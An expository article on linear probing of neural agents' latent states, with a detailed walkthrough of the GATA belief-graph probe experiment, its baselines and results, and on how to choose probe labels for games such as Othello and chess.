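# Linear probes of an agent's learned world state, with random and ground-truth baselines

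## What a linear probe of an agent's state measures

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to test whether a weighted sum of those numbers is enough to recover some fact. The network itself stays frozen. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and language models, to recover facts such as the class of a picture or the part of speech of a word. With an agent, the facts concern its world, such as which room the player is in, whether a door is open, or what lies on the table. A high score shows that a weighted sum of the agent's internal numbers can recover these facts. The agent may also keep track of them, but the score alone doesn't establish that.

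### An agent that sees part of its world

An agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions that affect it. The world state is all the facts about the environment at a given step, as the simulator records them. A chess program observes the whole board, but in a game with several rooms, the agent usually observes only the room where the player stands. This is called partial observation.

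Suppose the agent sees a knife on the kitchen table, then walks into the hallway. The new observation mentions a carpet and two doors but no knife. The knife is still in the kitchen, and the agent will need to know that when the game asks for a chopped carrot. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the same problem for a robot in an office building. If the robot chooses its action from the latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. To do better, it needs to remember what it has done and seen.

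A neural agent keeps that memory in its latent state, the internal numbers it uses to choose actions. These may be a vector that a recurrent network updates at every step, the activations of one layer of a language model, or a table of relations between objects, as in the text-game agent GATA. Training sets the numbers without anyone assigning them a meaning in advance, so printing them out doesn't show what they represent.

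The belief state is something else: it is what the agent's history supports about the world. Kaelbling and colleagues define it as a probability distribution over world states and give the rule for updating it. If b(s) is the old probability of state s, and the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new probability of a state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

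Here T is the chance that the action leads from s to s′, O is the chance of the observation in s′, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The update first accounts for where things may have moved, then reweights each possibility by how well it fits what the agent sees.

Suppose the house also has a cook who, at each step, carries the knife from the kitchen to the pantry with probability 0.1 and never brings it back. One step after the player leaves, the belief state gives a probability of 0.9 that the knife is in the kitchen, and after two steps 0.81. If the player then opens the pantry and finds no knife, the pantry's probability drops to 0 and the kitchen's returns to 1. The world state never contains a probability, because the knife is always in one room or the other.

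The history and the rules of the environment determine the belief state, whether or not any agent computes it. The latent state is whatever the agent carries, and it may not contain the belief state, even roughly. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it does by training a separate classifier on the latent state. In the simplest test, an agent moved at random in a square room, saw only a five-by-five patch around itself, and had learned by predicting future observations. The classifier predicted the agent's position and orientation. Early in the episode, its prediction was spread over many cells. When the top wall came into view at step 32, the prediction narrowed to three neighbouring states, and after about twenty more steps to one. So the latent state carried the uncertainty as well as the best guess. However, the classifier was a small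 neural network, so it could do more than a linear probe.

### The probe itself

Write z for the latent state as a vector. For a yes-or-no fact, a linear probe has one weight for each number in z, collected in a vector w, and one extra number b, the bias (no relation to the belief b above). Its score is

s = w·z + b

where w·z means: multiply each number by its weight and add up the products. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so that a score of 0 gives 0.5 and large positive scores approach 1. For a fact with several possible values, such as which of six rooms holds the knife, the probe has a weight vector and a bias for each value. The softmax function then divides e raised to each score by the sum of all six such terms, which yields six probabilities that add up to 1.

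The researcher runs the agent, stores z at many steps, and takes the right answer y (1 or 0) from the simulator. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, while the agent's weights stay fixed. The loss is −ln p when the answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) when it is no, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and grows without limit as the probe becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The researcher judges the probe by its score on test states that were not used to train it.

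With a latent state of just two numbers, a training step can be worked out by hand. Suppose the label is 1 when the knife is in the kitchen, and the training data are the states (2, 1) with label 1 and (0, 2) with label 0. If w starts at (0, 0) and b at 0, both probabilities are 0.5 and the total loss is 2 × 0.693 = 1.386. Each state contributes (p − y)z to the gradient of the loss with respect to w. The first contributes −0.5 × (2, 1) = (−1, −0.5) and the second contributes 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 1), so the gradient is (−1, 0.5). The contributions to the bias gradient, −0.5 and 0.5, cancel. A gradient descent step of size 1 gives w = (1, −0.5) and b = 0, which reduces the loss to 0.515. The test set is three new states.

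| State z | Part of the data | Knife in kitchen | Score | Probability | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | training | yes | 1.5 | 0.82 | yes |
| (0, 2) | training | no | −1.0 | 0.27 | no |
| (3, 2) | test | yes | 2.0 | 0.88 | yes |
| (1, 3) | test | no | −0.5 | 0.38 | no |
| (1, 1) | test | no | 0.5 | 0.62 | yes (wrong) |

Held-out accuracy is two out of three. The probe's decision boundary is the straight line where the first number equals half the second, and the probe predicts "kitchen" for points on one side of it. With five hundred numbers instead of two, the boundary is a flat surface in a five-hundred-dimensional space, and the arithmetic is the same.

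Partial observation limits the accuracy of any such probe. Two steps after the player leaves the cook at work in the kitchen, even an agent with a perfect belief state can assign only a 0.81 probability to the cook being in the kitchen. A probe that recovered this belief exactly would answer "kitchen" and be wrong in 19% of such cases.

### Why a weighted sum

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a linear classifier to each layer of an image network while blocking the classifier's training signal from reaching the network. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed throughout the model. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, identifies two 2015 studies as perhaps the first examples of the method. Those studies predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word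 vectors.

Alain and Bengio's argument for linearity starts from the fact that a network's layers can only keep or lose the information that the pixels hold about a picture's class. Yet when they probed ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block. The error fell because the layers had changed the information into a form that a weighted sum could pick up. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a dump of hexadecimal digits. The digits hold more information than the photograph, but a person couldn't use them to decide whether to run away.

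A linear probe therefore tests whether a fact is easy to read out, which is a stricter condition than whether the fact is present. Suppose the knife is in the kitchen exactly when one of two latent numbers is 1 and the other is 0. The two numbers together determine whether the knife is in the kitchen, but no linear probe can get all four combinations right. It would need b < 0 for the state (0, 0), and both w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the two kitchen states. Adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0, so the probe must also predict "kitchen" for (1, 1), which is wrong. A probe with a hidden layer can get all four right because it can compute whether the two numbers differ.

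The extra power of stronger probes is also a problem. If a representation loses nothing of its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it (Hewitt and Liang, 2019, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*). If an agent's latent state were just a transcript of the game, such a probe could recover every fact that follows from the transcript, even though the probe, not the agent, had worked those facts out. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so it can do much less of this itself. Its loss is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a poor score is unlikely to be an accident of optimisation.

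There is a theoretical reason to expect beliefs in particular to be linearly readable. The probability of the next observation is an average over the possible world states, weighted by how likely each one is, so it is a linear function of the belief state. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of transformers in games of chance, uses this to justify linear probes. If a network trained to predict what comes next stores its belief state in its activations, up to a linear transformation, then a linear probe can recover the relevant predictions. Much of the argument depends on the assumption that the network stores its belief state this way. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that the belief state cannot in general be recovered from the prediction, since two different beliefs can imply the same next observation. A network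 could therefore predict the next step well without preserving the difference between such beliefs.

### Decodable, learned, used

A probe may decode a fact from an agent's state even if the agent has not learned to represent it, and the agent may represent the fact without relying on it. Reports of probing experiments often infer learned representation from decoding, and then reliance from representation, without separate evidence for each.

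Showing that a fact is decodable requires a good score on held-out states, better than the probe could get by guessing the most common answer or by memorising. A low score is weaker evidence that the fact is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists it as a misuse of probing to conclude that a property is not encoded because a probe scored low. In the two-number puzzle above, the fact was fully present, but no linear probe could decode it.

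A probe of the trained agent cannot show by itself that the agent learned to represent the fact during training. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a network for handwritten digits cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2% before any training, when the weights were still random. A probe can also succeed because the observation states the fact. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed a language model in a text-rendered grid with a key and a locked door. Using the model's activations just before it began to reason, their probes identified whether it held the key with 100% accuracy on states the probes had not seen. But the prompt stated at every step whether the agent had the key, so the perfect score shows that the activations preserved a line of the input, not that the model had inferred anything. The knife seen from the hallway is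 a better test in this respect, since the current observation does not mention it. Even there, an untrained recurrent network carries some trace of earlier inputs. Showing that the agent learned the representation therefore requires a comparison with the same probe on the same states, with the effects of training removed from the agent.

It is harder still to show that an agent uses the information a probe finds, because a network can carry information that no later computation uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two co-authors trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models. Showing use requires an intervention that changes the latent state and tests whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

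Two 2026 studies reached different results on whether a model uses the information that a probe reads. Balcells and colleagues fed six open language models long sequences of letters from 40 small random processes with hidden states. Linear probes recovered the correct belief about the hidden state, with peak R² (the share of the variation that the probe accounts for) between 0.83 and 0.99. The team then edited the part of the activations that the probe had identified. Targeted edits left the models' predictions about as good as before, while writing in an unrelated belief made the predictions substantially worse, which is good evidence that they depended on that part. In the grid world of Okcu and colleagues, edits to activations gave only limited control over the agent's next move, even though the probes had read the key and the door so well. In three cases they describe, the model moved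 into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Such a weak effect does not prove that the information goes unused, because a second copy elsewhere in the network may sustain the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues observe of a related test. It does show that the perfect probe score was not enough to establish that the model used the information.

Even the first and weakest claim depends on the baselines used to judge the probe's score. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Suppose the same probe scores 85 on an untrained copy of the agent, the lower baseline, and 90 when given the best belief that the history allows, the upper baseline. Training then accounts for 2.8 points out of a possible 5. With baselines of 50 and 100, the same 87.8 would be a much stronger result.

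## A complete example: relations in a text-game agent's belief graph

In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*, Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020) introduced GATA (graph aided transformer agent), whose latent state, called a belief graph, is a table with a number for every possible relation between the named things in its world. In appendix D.5, they trained a linear probe to test whether the table held the relations that were true in the game. The test includes a lower baseline, an upper baseline and the state of a rival agent, so one set of figures illustrates the whole procedure. Researchers now run such probes on language-model agents, as in the grid world with the key and the locked door.

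### The cooking games

TextWorld is a program that generates text games. The player reads a description of the current room and replies with short commands such as "go west". In this study's games, the player has to cook a meal, which requires finding the recipe, gathering the ingredients from wherever the generator placed them, and preparing each one correctly, for instance by dicing it with a knife or roasting it in an oven. The player earns a point for each ingredient collected and for each correct preparation. A wrong preparation, such as slicing a carrot that should be diced, ends the game.

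The easiest games have one room and may need a single ingredient, while the hardest have six rooms and up to three ingredients. At every step the agent picks one command from the game's list of possible commands. Adhikari and colleagues trained their agents on 20 or 100 games per difficulty level and tested them on 20 others. The test games had new recipes and maps, so an agent that had only memorised where the fridge is would do badly.

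TextWorld stores the world state as a set of logical facts, and each action adds or deletes facts. Adhikari and colleagues treat these facts as a graph in which relations link entities, as in "toolbox in shed". Conditions such as "closed" and "sliced" count as entities too, so a closed toolbox appears as "toolbox is closed". In one example from the paper, the player walks from the backyard into a shed. The graph gains six facts, including "player at shed", "toolbox in shed" and "toolbox is closed", and loses "player at backyard".

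TextWorld can supply this graph in two versions at any step. The full graph holds every fact in the game, including the contents of rooms the player hasn't entered. The seen graph holds only what the player has observed since the game began. The probe's labels come from the seen graph, so they include only facts the agent had a chance to learn. The world changes only through the player's actions, so a fact in the seen graph stays true until the player changes it, and unobserved changes don't limit the probe's accuracy.

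### How GATA fills its belief graph

GATA has a graph updater, which reads the text and maintains the belief graph, and an action selector, which uses the graph to rank the possible commands. The belief graph has a number between −1 and 1 for each combination of 10 relation types and ordered pairs of 99 entities, or 10 × 99 × 99 = 98,010 numbers in total. The researchers gave GATA the names of the relations and entities, but not which relations hold between which entities.

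At step t the updater computes

Δgₜ = f_Δ(Gₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ)

hₜ = RNN(Δgₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Gₜ = f_d(hₜ)

Here G is the belief graph, A the action and O the observation text. The function f_Δ combines the old graph, the last action and the new text into a vector that represents what has changed. A recurrent network merges this change into its hidden vector h, which carries information from one step to the next. The decoder f_d, a small two-layer network, then expands h into the full graph.

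All 98,010 entries of the graph are computed from the 64 numbers in the hidden vector, so the graph can't hold any information that the vector lacks. The expansion changes the layout by giving every pair of entities ten numbers of its own. This makes a large difference to a linear probe, which can read the relation between the player and the kitchen from that pair's ten numbers instead of having to find it in a vector that describes the whole house.

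Adhikari and colleagues trained the updater in two alternative ways before the agent played for reward. In observation generation (OG), a text decoder receives the belief graph and the last action and has to reproduce the current observation word by word. The loss is the sum, over the words of the observation, of

−ln p(word | earlier words, Gₜ, Aₜ₋₁)

so the updater learns to put into the graph whatever helps the decoder predict the text. In contrastive observation classification (COC), a discriminator replaces the decoder. It receives the graph together with either the real observation or one drawn at random from the rest of the data, and has to tell which it has. The graph then need not carry grammar or phrasing, only enough to recognise the right text. The COC discriminator was correct on 97% of test cases.

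The training data came from a separate collection of TextWorld games, in which the researchers followed each game's walkthrough (the list of commands that solves it) and also made random moves off that path. Neither method compared the belief graph with a true graph. After this training, the researchers froze the updater and trained only the action selector on the games' rewards.

Both training tasks concern the current observation, which is also one of the updater's inputs. An updater could therefore do well at either task by copying the latest text into the graph, without keeping any information about the other rooms. It can carry that information from step to step in h, but the loss does not directly require it.

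Neither task guarantees that the graph's relations are correct, either. In one test example from the paper, the real text describes a cookbook on the table and a knife on the counter. The OG decoder, working from the belief graph, described a knife on the table and a cookbook on the counter. It got all four objects right and both relations wrong, though one example isn't enough to tell whether the errors came from the graph or the decoder.

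### Why the graph needs a probe

The number stored in the belief graph for "at", "player" and "kitchen" may not show whether the player is in the kitchen. The researchers only named the cells, and nothing in the training forces the cell named "at" to hold the relation "at", or a large number to mean that the relation holds. In *Generalization on Text-based Games using Structured Belief Representations*, a master's thesis that contains the same probing experiment, Adhikari (2020) cautions that higher values in the graph do not necessarily indicate a stronger relation.

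Pictures of the graph don't help much either. For the relation "is", the true graph is almost empty, since few things have any given condition, while GATA's learned graph has sizeable values nearly everywhere. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that some of these values reflect grammar and other features useful for the training tasks. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (2020), one reviewer found it unclear what the picture represented and wanted more analysis of the knowledge in the graphs. The probe in the appendix provides that kind of analysis. It learns how the ten numbers of a cell relate to the ten relations, so the cell names need not be right.

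### The probe, step by step

The researchers followed the walkthroughs of 120 games and stored GATA's belief graph and TextWorld's seen graph at every step. They used 100 games to train the probe and kept 20 for testing. They took several pairs of entities from each step and labeled each pair with a list of ten zeros and ones, with a one for each relation that holds between the pair in the seen graph. Positive pairs have at least one relation. Negative pairs are plausible but unrelated at that step, so their labels are all zeros.

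For a pair of entities i and j, the probe receives three inputs. The first is Gᵢⱼ, the ten numbers that the belief graph stores for the pair. The other two are hᵢ and hⱼ, embeddings of the two entities, which are lists of numbers that identify each entity and stay the same throughout. (They have nothing to do with the hidden vector hₜ.) The paper describes the probe only as a linear function of the three inputs. Written out, its score for relation r is

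sᵣ = wᵣ·Gᵢⱼ + uᵣ·hᵢ + vᵣ·hⱼ + bᵣ

and the sigmoid turns each of the ten scores into a probability pᵣ. If each embedding has 100 numbers, as the node embeddings in GATA's graph encoder do, the probe has 210 weights and a bias for each relation, or 2,110 trainable numbers in total.

The loss is binary cross-entropy, summed over the ten relations:

L = −Σᵣ [ yᵣ ln pᵣ + (1 − yᵣ) ln(1 − pᵣ) ]

Suppose the player is in the bedroom. The pair (player, bedroom) has a one for "at" and nine zeros. If the probe gives "at" a probability of 0.8 and every other relation 0.05, the loss is −ln 0.8 − 9 ln 0.95 = 0.223 + 0.462 = 0.685. The pair (player, kitchen) has ten zeros, so the same probabilities would give a loss of −ln 0.2 − 9 ln 0.95 = 1.609 + 0.462 = 2.071. To get a low loss on both pairs, the probe must give "at" a high probability for the bedroom and a low one for the kitchen.

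A few steps later the player walks into the kitchen, and the two labels swap. The embeddings of player, bedroom and kitchen haven't changed, so Gᵢⱼ is the only input to the probe that can reflect the move. This is why the dataset needs negative pairs. If every player–room pair were positive, the probe could learn from the embeddings alone to predict "at" for any player and room, and it would always be right without using the belief graph.

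The researchers trained only the probe's own weights, for 10 epochs (passes through the data), using Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.0001. They counted an exact match when all ten of the probe's yes-or-no answers for a pair were correct, and they reported results for positive and negative pairs separately. According to the thesis, Adhikari devised the probing methods, and Marc-Alexandre Côté, another of the first authors, provided the games and data for them.

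### The results, line by line

Besides the two versions of GATA, the researchers probed a graph filled with random numbers, a graph taken from the simulator's seen graph, and the state of Tr-DRQN, a rival agent that reads the same text and has a recurrent memory but no graph. Each cell of the table gives the score on the test games before the slash and the score on the probe's training games after it.

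| State given to the probe | Exact match: positive pairs | Exact match: negative pairs | Exact match: average | F1: positive pairs | F1: negative pairs | F1: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| True (seen) graph | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
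| Tr-DRQN | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
| GATA, trained by OG | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| GATA, trained by COC | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.76 |

Each F1 figure is within 0.02 of the matching exact-match figure, and the paper does not make clear which version of F1 it uses, so exact match is the safer measure.

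**Random graph.** When random numbers replace the belief graph, the probe gets every positive pair wrong and nearly every negative pair right. This is because, when the input carries no information about a label, the loss is lowest if the probe's probability equals the label's frequency in the training data. Suppose that 100 of 200 pairs are negative and that "is" holds for 40 of the positive ones. The expected loss per pair for "is" is −0.2 ln p − 0.8 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.2. The other relations are probably rarer. Even a relation that held for every positive pair would only reach 0.5, because half of the pairs have no relation. So each of the ten probabilities stays below 0.5, and the probe predicts "no relation" for every pair.

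Predicting no relation is wrong for every positive pair and correct for every negative pair, so it scores 0.5 when the two kinds are weighted equally. The reported average is slightly lower, at 0.49. Adhikari and colleagues write that the probe "always outputs zeros", which is very nearly true. A probe that always did so would score 1.00 on negative pairs, so this one must have predicted a relation for about one negative pair in a hundred.

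The same reasoning explains why the random graph has the best score in the table on negative pairs, ahead of every learned state and even the true graph. A probe gets a negative pair wrong only when it predicts a relation, and the probe on the random graph hardly ever does. A probe whose input contains real information will predict relations, and some of those predictions will be wrong. With the OG graph, the probe gets 70% of positive pairs right and wrongly predicts a relation for 14% of negative ones. The negative score alone is therefore a misleading measure of how well a representation captures the game.

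The probe scored 0.00 on positive pairs even though it had the entity embeddings here too, so knowing the two entities was not enough for it to name their relation. The negative pairs had worked as intended. Adhikari and colleagues conclude that nobody could predict the relations correctly without the information in the belief graph. The baseline doesn't support a claim that strong, because they did not probe an untrained updater or the text of the observation alone.

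They report that each random graph was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and "kept fixed throughout the probing task". This most likely means they drew one random graph for each stored step and reused it in every epoch, so the probe saw the same noise for the same example each time. It could also mean they used a single random graph for all steps. In that case the ten numbers for a pair would act as one more embedding, which would identify the pair but contain nothing about the current state of the game. Under the first reading, the probe could have memorised the noise for each training example, but its score on positive training pairs is also 0.00, so it did not, and the conclusion is the same under both readings. The noise differs from a learned graph in scale, since about a third of its values fall outside the range from −1 to 1.

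The **true graph** input contains the label, so the probe only has to copy it. The score of 0.97 on new games, though short of 1.00, shows that the training procedure works and that a linear probe can do the task when the information is explicit in the input.

For **Tr-DRQN**, the researchers replaced the agent's action scorer with the text decoder from OG and trained it on the same data with the same objective. They then collected its hidden vectors along the same walkthroughs. The probe got 61% of positive pairs right, so an ordinary recurrent memory trained to reproduce text contains a good deal of information about which relations hold.

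The paper doesn't explain how this vector entered the probe. A belief graph has ten numbers for each pair, but a hidden vector covers the whole step and has no separate entry for a pair such as the player and the kitchen. The simplest possibility is that the whole vector replaced Gᵢⱼ, next to the same two embeddings. In a purely additive probe, it would then shift the scores of all pairs at a given step by the same amount, which would severely limit what the probe could read from it. Part of Tr-DRQN's deficit could therefore come from the format in which the probe received the memory rather than from what the memory contained. Adhikari and colleagues note that the hidden vectors could in theory hold the same information as GATA's graphs, because both agents compute their states from the same text.

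GATA's belief graphs average 0.78 when trained with OG and 0.75 when trained with COC. OG covers about 60% of the distance from the lower baseline (0.49) to the upper one (0.97), COC 54% and Tr-DRQN 48%. By this measure, the probe recovers from Tr-DRQN, an agent without a graph, most of what it recovers from GATA. OG's lead over Tr-DRQN is nine points on positive pairs and three on negative pairs. The three-point gap between OG and COC is weak evidence of a real difference, because the paper gives a single figure for each case, with no spread over repeated runs, and many of the pairs from the 20 test games resemble one another.

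### The distance to the true graph

The best learned graph scores 19 points below the true one, and on positive pairs the gap is 27 points. Adhikari and colleagues offer two explanations. The belief graph may have lost information, because a neural network rewrites it at every step and errors can build up. Or the graph may contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't easily extract.

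The OG graph scores 0.78 on both the probe's training games and the test games, so differences between the two sets of games don't explain the probe's failure. The probe can't fit even the examples it was trained on, which is what either of the two explanations would predict.

Choosing between the two is harder because the probe sees only the ten numbers in the cell for its pair. Neither OG nor COC requires the updater to store a fact about the player and the kitchen in that pair's cell, since the text decoder can draw on the whole graph. The probe would miss facts stored elsewhere, but the agent could still use them. A stronger probe, or one with access to the whole graph, would have helped to distinguish information missing from the graph from information this probe can't read, but the researchers report neither.

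The short training may also have contributed. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update, here 0.0001, so a weight needs some ten thousand updates to grow from 0 to 1. The paper does not give the number of pairs or the batch size, so the number of updates in ten epochs is unknown. The true graph consists of zeros and ones, which the probe can separate with moderate weights. In a learned graph, a true relation may differ from a false one only by small changes in several numbers, and the probe would then need larger weights, and therefore more updates, to tell them apart. Training was long enough for the probe to score high on the true graph, but it may have been too short for a learned one.

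The seen graph contains facts about the player's current room and about rooms visited earlier, but the researchers also do not report separate scores for the two. GATA's training tasks reward it directly only for the current text. A score of 0.70 on positive pairs could therefore come from a graph that is good on all the rooms, or from one that is excellent on the current room and poor on the rest. The difference matters a lot for an agent that must remember the knife after leaving the kitchen.

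### Probe scores and game scores

If a better belief graph made a better player, the probe's ranking should match the agents' scores in the games. Adhikari and colleagues compare each agent with Tr-DQN, which reads the current text and has no memory. They average the relative improvement in score over five difficulty levels (the fifth mixes the other four) and both training set sizes. On unseen games, Tr-DRQN was 3.9% better than Tr-DQN. An action selector that received TextWorld's full graph, and so needed no updater, was 81.6% better.

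GATA falls between them. The researchers tested it with the graph alone and with both the graph and the current text. They initialised the action selector's graph encoder, the network that turns the belief graph into vectors, with either random weights or weights learned during OG or COC training.

| How GATA learned its graph | Input to the action selector | Encoder starts from random weights | Encoder starts from pre-trained weights |
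|---|---|---|---|
| OG | graph | +8.0% | +4.8% |
| OG | graph and text | +14.6% | +20.4% |
| COC | graph | +20.2% | +13.6% |
| COC | graph and text | +24.2% | +6.7% |

The probe and game rankings broadly agree. The true graph comes first in both, and Tr-DRQN comes below GATA in both. But a linear probe recovers more relations from OG than from COC, while COC does better in the games in three of the four like-for-like comparisons. When the action selector gets only the graph, and so relies on it most, COC does better with either kind of encoder.

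One possible reason is that a meal depends on a few facts, such as where the carrot is and whether it is diced, while the probe's average weights every sampled pair equally. A graph could be worse overall but better on the facts that earn points. The action selector also processes the whole graph through several layers, so it can use information that a linear probe can't. Adhikari similarly argues that the pre-trained encoder weights often failed to help GATA because the OG and COC objectives are very different from earning reward.

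The game scores are also fragile. The largest gain in the table, 24.2%, is an average over ten results, and it would be about 10% without one of them. In that result, with 20 training games at difficulty level 3, Tr-DQN scored 16.7 and this version of GATA scored 41.7, a 150% improvement measured on 20 test games. On the training games, the versions of GATA that received only the graph scored 8% to 10% below Tr-DQN. The graph seems to have helped the agents on new games but not on familiar ones, which fits the claim that it aids generalisation but makes a simple link between probe score and playing strength less likely.

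The two rankings also compare somewhat different things. The probe's true graph is the seen graph, while the agent that improved by 81.6% received the full graph and could locate a carrot in a room it had never entered. Even an accurate belief graph built from observations could not match that. The probed Tr-DRQN was also trained to reproduce text, while the one that played the games was trained on rewards. The comparison is more direct for GATA because its updater stayed frozen during play. Even so, the probe used graphs from expert walkthroughs, while the action selector used graphs from the agent's own, less competent play.

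Access to true graphs during training did not ensure good play either. In a variant called GATA-GTP, the researchers trained the updater on true graphs from the separate game collection and had it mark each fact as present or absent instead of giving it a graded value. The variant scored 1.2% below Tr-DQN when it used the graph alone and 14.9% above it when it also used the text. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the updater's errors accumulated, since a wrong fact stays in such a graph until another update deletes it. A second reviewer of *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* remarked that one of the paper's supposed upper bounds was not an upper bound.

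## Choosing the facts to decode and building the dataset

Adhikari and colleagues had to choose their labels, negative pairs and test games before they could train a probe. Choices like these can change a probe's score by tens of points even if the agent stays the same.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct source of labels is the simulator's own memory. A grid-world program stores the position of the key, and the researcher can save it at every step next to the agent's latent state. TextWorld stores logical facts, or predicates, that can be used directly as labels. If a robot simulator stores coordinates, the researcher needs a rule for how close a cup must be to a table to count as "on" it, and mistakes in that rule will look like mistakes in the agent's latent state.

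If nobody saved the simulator's state, you can sometimes rebuild it by applying a rule to the log. In Othello, a board game played on an eight-by-eight board, each move places a disc and flips the opposing discs it traps in a line, so the list of moves determines the whole board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, chose the board as their probe target partly because a short program can compute it from the moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, derives exact labels from chess moves in a similar way. Its labels include variables in the style of FEN, a standard chess notation that also records facts not visible on the board, such as the right to castle.

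The rule used to compute the labels has to match the world the agent learned. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on variants of Othello in which the same moves lead to different boards. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Labels computed with the standard rules would be wrong for a model trained on that variant, so the probe would score badly however well the model tracked its own game.

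The researcher also has to choose the token (the unit of text a language model processes) at which each label applies. Some chess models receive a move as two tokens, and the board changes only after the second. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) therefore trains and tests its probes only on tokens that complete a move. With a language-model agent, the choice may be, for example, between the last token of the observation and the last token of the agent's reasoning, since the agent may work out a fact in between.

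Some facts are poor targets because the current input already contains them, like the key that the grid-world prompt listed at every step. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, with a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and instructions. The image shows the current scene, which barely changes between steps, so decoding the current scene or the next one would prove little. They subtracted the model's embedding of the current scene from its embedding 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps later and trained probes to predict the difference, using 400 episodes with 66,931 steps. This removes the easy part of the target, but the labels now come from the model's own embeddings, so the probe can't show whether those embeddings describe the world correctly.

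### Everything that is true, or what the agent could know

Suppose a house has six rooms with two objects in each, and the player has visited two rooms. An agent with a perfect memory knows where four objects are. If the labels cover only what the player has seen, a probe that reads this memory gets four out of four. If they cover the full world, the probe must also place eight objects that the player hasn't found. Guessing among the four unvisited rooms, it gets two of the eight right on average, so its score falls to 6 out of 12, or 50%, even though the agent has made no mistake. Full labels also make differences between agents harder to see, because only four of the twelve labels depend on memory.

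Full labels can also raise a probe's score for the wrong reason. If the game generator usually puts carrots in the fridge, a probe can learn from the training games to predict "fridge" for every carrot, whether or not the player has opened the fridge. Full labels make sense when the research question is whether the agent has learned such regularities, or when the history determines the entire state. In Othello and chess, the moves determine the whole board, so the full labels and the seen labels are the same.

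Seen labels take more work because the researcher needs a program that follows the observations and adds each fact when the player could first have learned it. The researcher must also decide whether to include facts the player could deduce. For example, a player who walks north from the hallway into the kitchen can infer that the hallway lies to the south, even if the text doesn't mention it.

A fact missing from a seen graph may be false or merely undiscovered. While the fridge is closed, the pair (carrot, fridge) has no relation in the seen graph even if the carrot is inside. Treating that pair as a negative would train the probe to predict "no" where the right label is "unknown". It is safer to give such pairs a third label and then either leave them out or score them separately.

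Facts the player has seen can also become outdated if the world changes while the player is elsewhere, as in the house where a cook may move the knife. The label then has to be either the last place the player saw the knife, which tests memory, or the probability that the belief update assigns to each room, which tests whether the agent also accounts for the chance that the cook moved it.

### The frame in which a fact is stated

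The same fact can be easy or impossible for a linear probe to decode, depending on how the label describes it. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of legal Othello moves without giving it a board or the rules. After it had trained on 20 million randomly played games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

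To find out whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. The linear probes' lowest error rate at any layer was 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. MLP probes, which have a hidden layer, reached an error rate of 1.7%, but stayed above 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

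In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Black discs were therefore "mine" on odd steps and "yours" on even steps, and white discs were the reverse. With these labels, a linear probe's error fell to 0.4%.

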